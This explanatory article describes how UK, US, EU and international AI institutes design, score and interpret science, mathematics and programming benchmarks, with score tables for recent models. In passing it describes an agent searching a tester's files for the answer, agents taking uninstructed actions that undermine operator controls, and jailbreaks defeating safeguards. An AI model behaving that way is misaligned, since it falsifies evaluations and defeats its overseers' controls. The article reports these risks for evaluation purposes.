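# How government safety institutes test AI in science, mathematics and programming, and what they do with the results

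## What a capability benchmark is and which government bodies use them

Several governments now employ scientists and engineers to test advanced AI models, chiefly large language models from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The best-known teams work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and at a centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Much of their work is testing what models can do, such as solve a chemistry problem, prove a theorem, or find and fix a bug in a program. A basic tool for this is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which testers give to many models to compare them.

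### From question to score

Take an invented chemistry question. A chemist mixes 50 mL of 0.10 M acetic acid (pKa 4.76) with 25 mL of 0.10 M sodium hydroxide; what is the pH of the mixture, to two decimal places? This is one item, the usual name for a single question or task in a benchmark. Whoever wrote the item also wrote down the correct answer, 4.76. (The hydroxide neutralises exactly half of the acid, and at that point the pH equals the pKa.)

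The tester's software sends the model a prompt containing the question and an instruction to put the final answer on the last line after the word "Answer". The model writes out some working and ends with 4.76. A scorer then turns that text into a score. For this item, the scorer can be a few lines of code that look for "Answer" on the last line, read the figure after it, and award 1 if it is within 0.01 of the correct answer and 0 otherwise, including when "Answer" is missing. Where the answer is a paragraph or a proof, testers need a human marker, or a second language model that compares the answer with a marking guide.

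The scorer's rules can give a zero to a model that understands the chemistry. A model that writes "about 4.8" instead of 4.76 has probably understood the problem, but it gets 0. A model that reaches 4.76 but leaves out the required word "Answer" also gets 0, which would be fair in a test of following instructions but is a measurement error in a test of chemistry.

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. With $N$ items and a score $s_i$ of 0 or 1 on each,

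$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

A model that answers 150 of 200 items correctly has an accuracy of 75%, but that figure means little without a comparison. If every item offered four options, blind guessing would score about 25%. Testers therefore like to have a human baseline, the measured performance of people, usually experts, on the same items. If twenty doctoral students in chemistry averaged 60%, the model beat those students on those questions, given the time and reference books the testers allowed them. The comparison would not show whether the model could run the students' experiments.

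Chance also affects the score. If the 200 items are a sample from all the questions the writers might have set, the standard error of the model's 75% accuracy is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 200}$, or about 3 percentage points, so a rival model's 77% would be weak evidence that it knows more chemistry.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that ran until 31 March 2026, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. The vocabulary is also unsettled, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) is an attempt to organise the terms that groups already use without imposing new ones.

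### Three kinds of test

Questions with one checkable answer, like the pH item, are inexpensive to run and repeatable. A tester can put thousands of them to a new model in a day without a human marker. However, they represent scientific and programming work poorly, because little of that work consists of producing one number.

Agent tasks come closer to that work. An agent is a model running inside software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. The tester gives the agent a goal, such as repairing a program so that it passes a set of checks, and the scorer usually inspects the state of the program at the end. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes, left agents out of its first guidance on good practice. It said that testing them raises extra questions of method, including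 the agent's reliability, the design of the scaffold and the set-up of the sandbox, which is the closed-off computer in which the agent works (NAAIMES, 2026).

Studies of people using a model measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. In the chemistry example, researchers could randomly split novices into two halves, give one half the model and the other only a web search, and ask everyone to prepare the buffer solution at a bench. The difference in success between the two halves is the uplift. Such a study is slow and expensive, and its result depends on how well the participants use the model, but it comes closest to measuring what a security official wants to know. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), the institute's chair expressed particular interest in the uplift that agents might give a malicious actor in cybercrime, chemistry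 or biology.

France's institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, recommends that evaluators who are short of time and computing power start with light tests and go deeper only where those tests give some signal. Its advice appears in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary of the Network's recent work.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards stop

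A benchmark in science, mathematics or programming tests a model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone asks it to and gives it a fair chance. Capability is easily confused with two other properties.

A model's tendencies, or propensities, are the things it does without being told to. Suppose an agent cannot solve the pH item and searches the tester's files for the answer. The search shows a tendency as well as a capability, because the agent was able to search the files and chose to do so without instruction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes an October 2026 document in which NIST and two American security agencies defined a formal term for serious cases, "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The agencies do not treat an action as uninstructed if an outside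 attacker planted the instruction.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access limits that stop a model from giving harmful help. If the acetic acid in the example were an ingredient of a nerve agent, a capability test would establish whether the model can work out the synthesis, and a safeguard test would establish whether a determined user can get the synthesis out of the product on sale. The two tests can give opposite results. In April 2024 UK AISI tested publicly available models on cyber attack, chemistry and biology, autonomous work and safeguards. It found that the models struggled in some domains and in others offered knowledge that people could use for good or harm. It also found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a refusal, defeated the safeguards.

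If testers have only the public version of a model, it scores 0 when it refuses to answer, just as it does when it doesn't know the answer. Developers therefore often give the American centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

### The bodies and their mandates

The British government set up **UK AISI** in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at the time of the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. When its chair joined the government in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher; by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Its stated mission is "to equip governments with an empirical understanding of advanced AI." According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*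 (2025), the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment and shares its findings with the companies, national security partners and its counterparts abroad. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the companies' consent, which Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and others gave in general terms at Bletchley.

**The US centre at NIST** has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a date inferred from ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that changed federal vocabulary, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the centre became the Center for Advancing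 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, in a report CNA published as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The phrase "super intelligence" could mislead a newcomer. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order required agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence" and defined it as covering the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI. The name therefore does not affect which systems the centre tests. Agencies do not have to revise older documents, so the centre's earlier evaluations still carry the name CAISI.

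Its mandate is broader than the British one in one respect. According to NIST's home page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main contact in the US government for testing, and is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also compare AI systems from "adversary" countries with American ones, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in them.

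CAISI also has no power to compel companies, and works through voluntary agreements. Under the agreements it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, government evaluators can examine models before public release and test them again afterwards. By the time it signed them, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, Edwards reported. The White House framework for testing frontier models, which officials finished in August 2026, is also voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

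*NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes an AI testing programme at NIST that is separate from CAISI and starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety.

**The EU AI Office.** The Office is part of the European Commission and is the exception among these bodies in having legal powers over AI companies. British and American testers have no such powers if a company refuses them access. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers.

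Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network has no legal powers, but it helps institutes in different countries agree on how to measure AI. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance document, which covers topics such as choosing a benchmark, keeping evaluations comparable and logging results. The document leaves out two arguably harder subjects, how evaluators should build their own evaluations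 and how to interpret the results.

### Why security bodies test chemistry, mathematics and code

Government safety institutes test general skills mainly because harmful projects consist largely of ordinary technical steps. Someone who wants to make a toxic compound has to calculate quantities, purify a product and work out why a reaction failed. An intruder in a computer network has to read unfamiliar code and write working code. A model that does these tasks well can help both students and attackers, unless its safeguards prevent it from helping attackers. Some benchmarks test for this overlap directly. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, to help agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

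General questions are also easier to discuss in public. Canada's institute argued, in a piece that UK AISI summarised, that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive test material on chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber hazards. Publishing a question about acetic acid does not reveal how to make a weapon, but the question can then leak into the data companies use to train later models.

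Programming and mathematics also matter because AI researchers spend much of their time on them. A model strong enough at both could take over part of the work of building its successors, and capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could test them or design safeguards. The UK government has said that it funds research into the related risks of unintended autonomous behaviour and potential loss of control.

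General skill is only loosely linked to danger, however. A model can do well on chemistry exams and still be of little use to a novice with no laboratory experience. In 2024 UK AISI pointed out that many risks come from the setting in which people deploy a model, not from the model itself. INESIA advises evaluators to establish first which decision a test will inform and what result would change the next step. A mathematics score alone will rarely meet that standard, but it can serve as an early warning. A model that fails at undergraduate chemistry, even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, is unlikely to be able to plan a difficult synthesis. If scores jump between one model and the next, testers know where to spend money on slower studies.

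General benchmarks are easier to justify for comparing countries, because the comparison is itself what the government wants. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and CAISI could test them without an agreement with their makers.

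## How a safety institute builds a benchmark

A benchmark is useful to a government only if its scores help answer the government's question. This depends on what researchers call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The pH question has good construct validity in a test of undergraduate chemistry, but much less in a test of whether a model could guide someone through an experiment, because experiments involve impure reagents, broken equipment and results that make no sense.

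The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Test designers check that items cover every important part of the ability (content validity) and that scores predict performance outside the test (predictive validity). They also check that scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a benchmark of "chemical reasoning" ranks models exactly as a reading test does, it may be measuring little more than reading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

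*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to find out how often designers attend to any of this. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

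The counts are approximate, because a second expert re-read only 46 of the papers and the two readers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it could not include tests that governments keep secret. It mostly describes academic practice, but governments take many of their tests from academics.

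### From a risk to a set of tasks

**Stating the question.** NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's July guidance, tells evaluators to write down their purpose before they choose or run any tests. The purpose might be to find out whether a model could help a person with little training make a toxic compound. Without a written purpose, testers can easily run whatever benchmark is available and decide afterwards what it was for. The guidance also recommends preregistration, a practice from other sciences in which staff agree on the experiments, and even on a draft of the report, before they start work with the model.

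Making the compound takes several abilities, from planning the synthesis to troubleshooting a failed reaction, and the institute needs to score each one separately. If the calculation and troubleshooting sets are the same size, a model that gets 95% on calculations and 10% on troubleshooting has the same 52.5% average as a model that gets 52.5% on both, but the two models would give a novice very different help.

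Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers they reviewed defined what they were measuring, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. They use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to show how one score can mix several abilities. Its makers present it as a test of reasoning, but a model also has to read the problem correctly and do the arithmetic. A model that reasons well but miscalculates 17 × 24 gets no credit. They suggest letting the model give its answer as an expression, which the scoring software then calculates.

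**The tasks should represent the abilities being tested.** Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Convenience sampling, or taking items from easily available datasets, was the only method in 12.3% of cases and part of the method in another 27.0%. Items chosen this way may not cover the whole ability. For example, the American school competition AIME bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a high score is weak evidence of skill with awkward numbers. A better method is to list the kinds of problem that matter, such as the ways a purification can fail, and draw items from each kind.

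Automatic scoring can also distort the choice of tasks. NAAIMES warns that it pushes designers towards abilities a computer can mark easily. In the toxic-compound example, that would mean many calculations and little troubleshooting. UK AISI staff worked on this problem early. When most evaluations were sets of short questions, *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, set out a way to test models as scientific assistants, a job that involves tailoring complex knowledge to a particular user.

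### Writing, checking and marking the items

**Experts write and check the items.** The UK AI Security Institute has developed hundreds of question-and-answer pairs for its own tests. It prefers open questions, whose answers are typically 100 to 400 words long, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the wrong options.

Checking the questions matters as much as writing them. If 10 of 200 answer keys are wrong, a chemist who answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that scores higher has probably seen the faulty key. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from New York University, has a subset called Diamond that includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. The first condition catches faulty or ambiguous keys, and the second removes questions that don't require expertise.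 Of the benchmarks in the 2025 review, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% included questions generated by language models. Designers who don't recheck this material inherit its errors.

**A benchmark needs a human baseline**, but only 32.4% of the reviewed papers compared models with people. Baselines often rest on few people because experts' time is expensive. Suppose five chemists average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between individual scores. The standard error of that average is $15/\sqrt{5}$, or about 7 points, so a model at 68% has not clearly beaten chemists in general.

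**The institute sets a scoring rule.** Exact matching, as in the pH example, is by far the most common rule, and 81.3% of the reviewed benchmarks used it for at least some items. When a language model marks longer answers against a rubric (a marking guide), NAAIMES tells evaluators to compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. There is no settled way to build such a grader. RAND, an American research organisation, tested five methods, ranging from a single rubric to splitting up the criteria and letting software optimise the grader's instructions.

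The rule must also say how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving an item each time it tries. If one success in ten attempts earns the point, the model's chance of earning it is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

whereas an average over the ten attempts would give it about 0.1. The first rule suits a threat from someone who can recognise a correct answer and keep trying, as a hacker often can. The second is better for a novice chemist who can't tell a good protocol from a bad one.

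A small trial run of the benchmark on models exposes bugs, ambiguous instructions and graders that reject correct answers, provided somebody reads the transcripts. It also shows whether the difficulty is right. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), all five models compared scored 95% or more on each of the three mathematics sets, so those sets could barely separate them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found the same problem in biology, where many tasks no longer carry information and recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. However, designers can overcorrect by deleting every item that one pilot model solves, which gives that model an unfairly low starting score.

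The pilot is also the time to settle how many items the benchmark needs. Suppose two models score around 50% and the institute wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, at the usual 5% significance level. If it treats the two sets of results as independent, it needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} \approx 390$$

items. Comparing the models item by item usually reduces the number, because both find many of the same items hard. Few academic designers seem to do this kind of calculation: only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues read used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

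The last step is to decide what to publish. That depends partly on where the items came from.

### Four ways to get a benchmark

The quickest way is to **adopt an outside benchmark**. For science questions, CAISI has used FrontierScience, a public benchmark from OpenAI. CAISI only had to run it, and other testers can compare their results. The drawback is that the developer chose what to measure for its own reasons, and in this case it also builds some of the models being tested. OpenAI had no obvious advantage in July, when its GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 83.0%, each with a standard error of nearly 3 points.

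An institute can also **adapt existing exam problems**, as CAISI did when it built its mathematics sets from student competitions. This spares the institute the difficult work of writing good problems, and the answers are known to be short and checkable. But the sets are small (the largest has 58 problems), they test whatever the exam was designed to test, and the original problems may already be in models' training data.

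**Building a secret benchmark in-house** gives the institute control over every step above. CAISI built PortBench this way, a benchmark in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The same five models scored between 42% and 80% on it, so it separated them far better than the mathematics did. But the institute has to pay for all the expert time itself, and it has no outside users to find mistakes in the benchmark.

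The fourth option is to **commission a benchmark from a company**. DualChem comes from a joint research agreement between CAISI and Scale AI. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject, experts curated the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The arrangement brings in staff that a small government centre lacks, but this first benchmark was published 20 months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025. Scale also has a commercial interest in the approach, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could do the same in any field the government cared about.

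An in-house or commissioned benchmark is usually worth the cost when an institute has an urgent question about a dangerous ability. Existing tests, whether adopted unchanged or adapted, may be enough for a general comparison between models, as long as the best models don't already get the maximum score.

### Open items and held-out items

If an institute publishes its items, anyone can check the answer keys, rerun the test and argue about whether it measures the right thing. The items will also probably end up in training data, even if developers act in good faith. This contamination can raise a score without any gain in ability. GSM8K is public, and when other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them. Bean and colleagues interpret the drop as a likely sign of contamination.

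Keeping the items private avoids most of that, but outsiders then have to trust the institute. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 shows both the benefit and the drawback. Its maker, Z.ai, had placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated software benchmark. Practice on public tests may have raised GLM-5.2's scores on them, or the model may lack skill at translating programs. Readers can't see the items, which would help them judge, and the result comes from a government body with an official interest in comparing Chinese models with American ones.

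Held-out questions are also less secret than the term suggests. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never received the questions. But CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through commercial cloud services, so the questions left its control. Whether they stay out of training data depends on what those companies do with the prompts.

There are ways to soften the trade-off:

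- A designer can publish most of the items and hold back a comparable set. A model that does much better on the public set has probably seen it.
- Publishing the questions without the answers lets outsiders judge relevance, although a developer could still work out the answers and train on them.
- Software can generate fresh items for every test, which works for some programming and mathematics tasks and poorly for laboratory science.
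- A "canary string", a unique run of characters in every copy of the benchmark, helps developers filter it out of their training data. It protects only against accidents.

An institute that withholds hazardous test items can still publish its method, human baseline and error rates. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out the Canadian position that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. A secret benchmark would meet that standard more convincingly if independent experts inspected all its items under a confidentiality agreement.

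### NIST's tests on sequestered data

NIST is trying another arrangement, in which a neutral body holds someone else's questions. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) tests models on sequestered data, which NIST keeps hidden from model developers. NIST announced the programme in a bulletin of 27 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

The road map from NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers supply an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it, and receive measurements of how well leading models perform it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and rules may apply. Models must work with the programme's software interface. NIST tests them in the order they arrive, as capacity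 allows, but selects early datasets for ease of integration and likely impact.

NIST publishes a leaderboard that names each eligible model and gives its scores with measures of uncertainty, so developers cannot keep a poor result private. According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST protects the submitted models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

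The programme is still small, with three tasks and results from one model at launch. Testing was due to open in August. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, all three tasks involve image analysis by models that handle both pictures and text. One uses data on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), one uses genomics data and one uses video of events relevant to public safety. None tests whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyber attack. NIST wants to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases but has set no dates for the later phases.

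Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. NIST also warns against expecting results on these few tasks to carry over to new data. The programme is better protected against contamination than a public benchmark, but this does not improve its construct validity, because even an uncontaminated score on quantum-dot images does not establish any broader ability.

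### The official guidance

NIST's main guidance on benchmark testing is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. It is voluntary and is meant for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI. Its three parts cover defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance of July 2026 still cited the initial draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

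In its request for comments, NIST asked which of the practices were established and which were only emerging, and when automated benchmarks were less useful than other kinds of evaluation. One reply, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), argued that research on how reliably agents perform, which an average score can hide, was relevant. In another publication, AI 800-3, NIST uses results from 22 AI models to show that a more elaborate statistical model often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

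AI 800-2 helps evaluators choose among existing benchmarks. In August, NIST released a draft of AI 200-2 for organisations that want to build their own. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around the organisation's objectives. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The Network published its first list of agreed practices in February 2026, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these practices, evaluators should set clear objectives, make their work transparent and repeatable, and match the test conditions to the purpose, whether that is to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance. They should check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, and write headline findings that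 non-specialists can follow. They should also report uncertainty, test under realistic conditions, and consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

Few evaluators would object to the consensus, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called preliminary. The July guidance is more specific, and its advice on construct validity repeats several lines of the checklist from *Measuring what Matters* almost word for word. Parts of that academic review thus became official advice in about eight months, perhaps partly because one of its contributors worked at UK AISI.

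The Network left five questions open in February. Members had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which is an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. Some evaluators use one to keep a test tied to a concrete scenario, but others run public benchmarks that do not measure risk. Members also had not agreed on what to prioritise when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems rather than the models inside them.

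Members have since published their own answers to some of these questions. Singapore's institute took on the testing of whole systems, and UK AISI summarises its approach as identifying the relevant risks, building a realistic test environment, and measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it. The Network plans to turn to agents next.

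## Science and mathematics questions with checkable answers

Much of what governments publish about models' ability in science and mathematics comes from questions with one correct answer, which software can mark in seconds. CAISI uses five sets: GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience for science, and three sets of high-school competition problems for mathematics. The best models now get at least nine out of ten questions right in four of those sets, so testers have had to look for harder material to tell strong models apart. Some now use problems that no human has solved.

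### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has roughly 200 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by people with doctoral-level training. It includes only questions that passed both the expert and non-expert checks. Marking is trivial because the scorer just compares the letter the model chose with the answer key.

Each question has four options, so guessing inflates the score. If a model picks at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions it really knows, $k$, follows from its score $s$:

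$$k=\frac{s-0.25}{0.75}.$$

When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it couldn't solve a question, it solved only about 19% of the questions. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%, or about 89% after the same correction for guessing. The correction is rough, because a model can often rule out one or two options.

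The size of models' lead over experts depends on which experts they are compared with. OpenAI puts the expert baseline at 70%, while R&D World (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gives 81.2% for the expert validators. The best models have passed both figures, but their lead over 70% is about twice their lead over 81.2%. Question selection may explain part of the gap between the baselines. Diamond includes only questions that the validators answered correctly, so their scores on it will be higher than those of experts who see the questions for the first time.

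A high GPQA score is good evidence that a model can recall and combine graduate-level knowledge when given a problem and its possible answers, but much weaker evidence that it can do research. According to R&D World, the same Stanford report lists the best systems as scoring below 20% on a test of reproducing astrophysics papers.

### FrontierScience

OpenAI published FrontierScience in December 2025, when GPQA had little room left at the top. It has two tracks, which measure different things.

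The Olympiad track has 100 questions, none of them multiple choice, written by former medallists and national coaches from the international science olympiads. One sample chemistry question describes a chain of reactions between five unnamed compounds and gives clues to each, such as a molar mass of 96.08 g/mol for the starting material. The model has to work out all five structures and list them in a set format. Because a correct answer can take several forms, a language model compares each response with the answer key. OpenAI used GPT-5 for this in its own tests.

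Doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote the 60 tasks in the Research track. Each task might come up in a real project. In one, the model has to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-based dye affects the molecule's electronic structure and reactivity, and how a chemist could make the change. The grader awards up to 10 points against a rubric, with half points for partial explanations, and counts 7 or more as correct.

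In the first tests reported in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track. CAISI runs only the Olympiad track, using UK AISI's testing software, Inspect. A "FrontierScience" score in a CAISI table therefore measures skill at olympiad problems, and the same model could do far worse on the research tasks. CAISI's choice has a practical advantage because the Research track is marked with rubrics, which OpenAI concedes is less objective than checking a final answer. But it leaves out the half of the benchmark that is closer to a scientist's job.

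OpenAI's choice of questions also affects comparisons between companies. It discarded some tasks that its internal models could already solve, so it expects the benchmark to be somewhat biased against its models. That may account for some of the four-point lead that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had over GPT-5.5 in CAISI's July results. OpenAI has published the 160 questions in the two tracks and holds back more than 500 others to detect contamination.

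### Humanity's Last Exam and the contest problems

Humanity's Last Exam covers more subjects than either science set. Experts in many fields wrote its 2,500 questions, each of which is multiple-choice or has a short exact answer, according to Codesota's *Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026). CAISI used the exam in earlier evaluations and still counts those results in its combined measure of ability, but did not include it among the individual scores published in July. Models can rank quite differently on the exam than on a mathematics test. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, came last on the exam in OpenAI's own comparison table, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Yet OpenAI presented the same model as having reached the limit of what one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks can measure.

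The three mathematics sets that CAISI adapted from student competitions are public and at an advanced high-school level:

- SMT 2025 has 58 problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, in algebra, calculus, discrete mathematics and geometry.
- OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 problems from a mock version of the AIME competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance.
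- PUMaC 2024 has 55 problems from a Princeton competition, and CAISI left out any that needed a diagram.

Only the final answer counts, so a model gets full credit if it spots a pattern in small cases and extrapolates correctly without proving anything. A competition marker reading a full solution would not accept that.

### Scores that no longer separate the leaders

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published on 1 May and the July assessment of GLM-5.2 together cover seven models. All figures are percentages, and CAISI rounded the May scores to whole numbers. The two models in both evaluations have the same scores in each, apart from rounding.

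| Model | Published | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience (Olympiad) | OTIS-AIME 2025 | PUMaC 2024 | SMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | July | 92.9 | 83.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 95.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | July | 90.9 | 79.5 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | May, July | 95.5 | 79.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 91.4 | 74.5 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May, July | 90.4 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
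| Opus 4.6 | May | 91 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | May | 87 | 74 | 90 | 93 | 92 |

In the July assessment, the best and worst of the five models differ by less than one problem out of 30 on OTIS-AIME, about one out of 55 on PUMaC, and about two out of 58 on SMT. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scores at least 90% on all three.

Scores on GPQA Diamond are nearly as close together. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by five points, or about ten questions, which is only about twice the statistical error. FrontierScience still leaves some room for higher scores, with the seven models scoring between 72% and 83%.

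In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to instruct the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without this prompt, a larger difference than any between the five models on the contest sets.

Until quite recently, the contest sets could distinguish between models. In December 2025 CAISI (2025) reported OTIS-AIME scores of 91.9% for GPT-5, 66.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 58.3% for DeepSeek R1. The 25-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4 was meaningful on a set of 30 problems. By May 2026 the newer Opus 4.6 had reached 92%, and CAISI does not appear to have published a new table of these scores since July.

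Old question sets still have two uses. They can cheaply show that a new model is behind the leaders, as a score of 60% on OTIS-AIME clearly would. They can also show whether a tester has set up a model properly. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and a 2026 AIME set to check that it had installed and configured GLM-5.2 correctly. A much lower score would have pointed to a fault in the set-up.

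### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, made by the non-profit research organisation Epoch AI, is an attempt to keep the exam format but make the questions much harder. Mathematicians wrote and vetted several hundred original problems, nearly all of them unpublished. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). CAISI's tables do not include FrontierMath.

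Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes a set of mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The current version has 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of the problems are public, and scores normally cover only the rest.

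**How a program checks the answer.** The model can reason and run its own Python code, using up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The scoring software runs the function for up to 30 seconds and awards 1 or 0. The software compares mathematical objects rather than text, which avoids the problem with the pH question, where "about 4.8" earned nothing. It can also handle a number hundreds of digits long. But it does not check the reasoning, so a model that guesses the right formula from numerical experiments scores the same as one that derives it.

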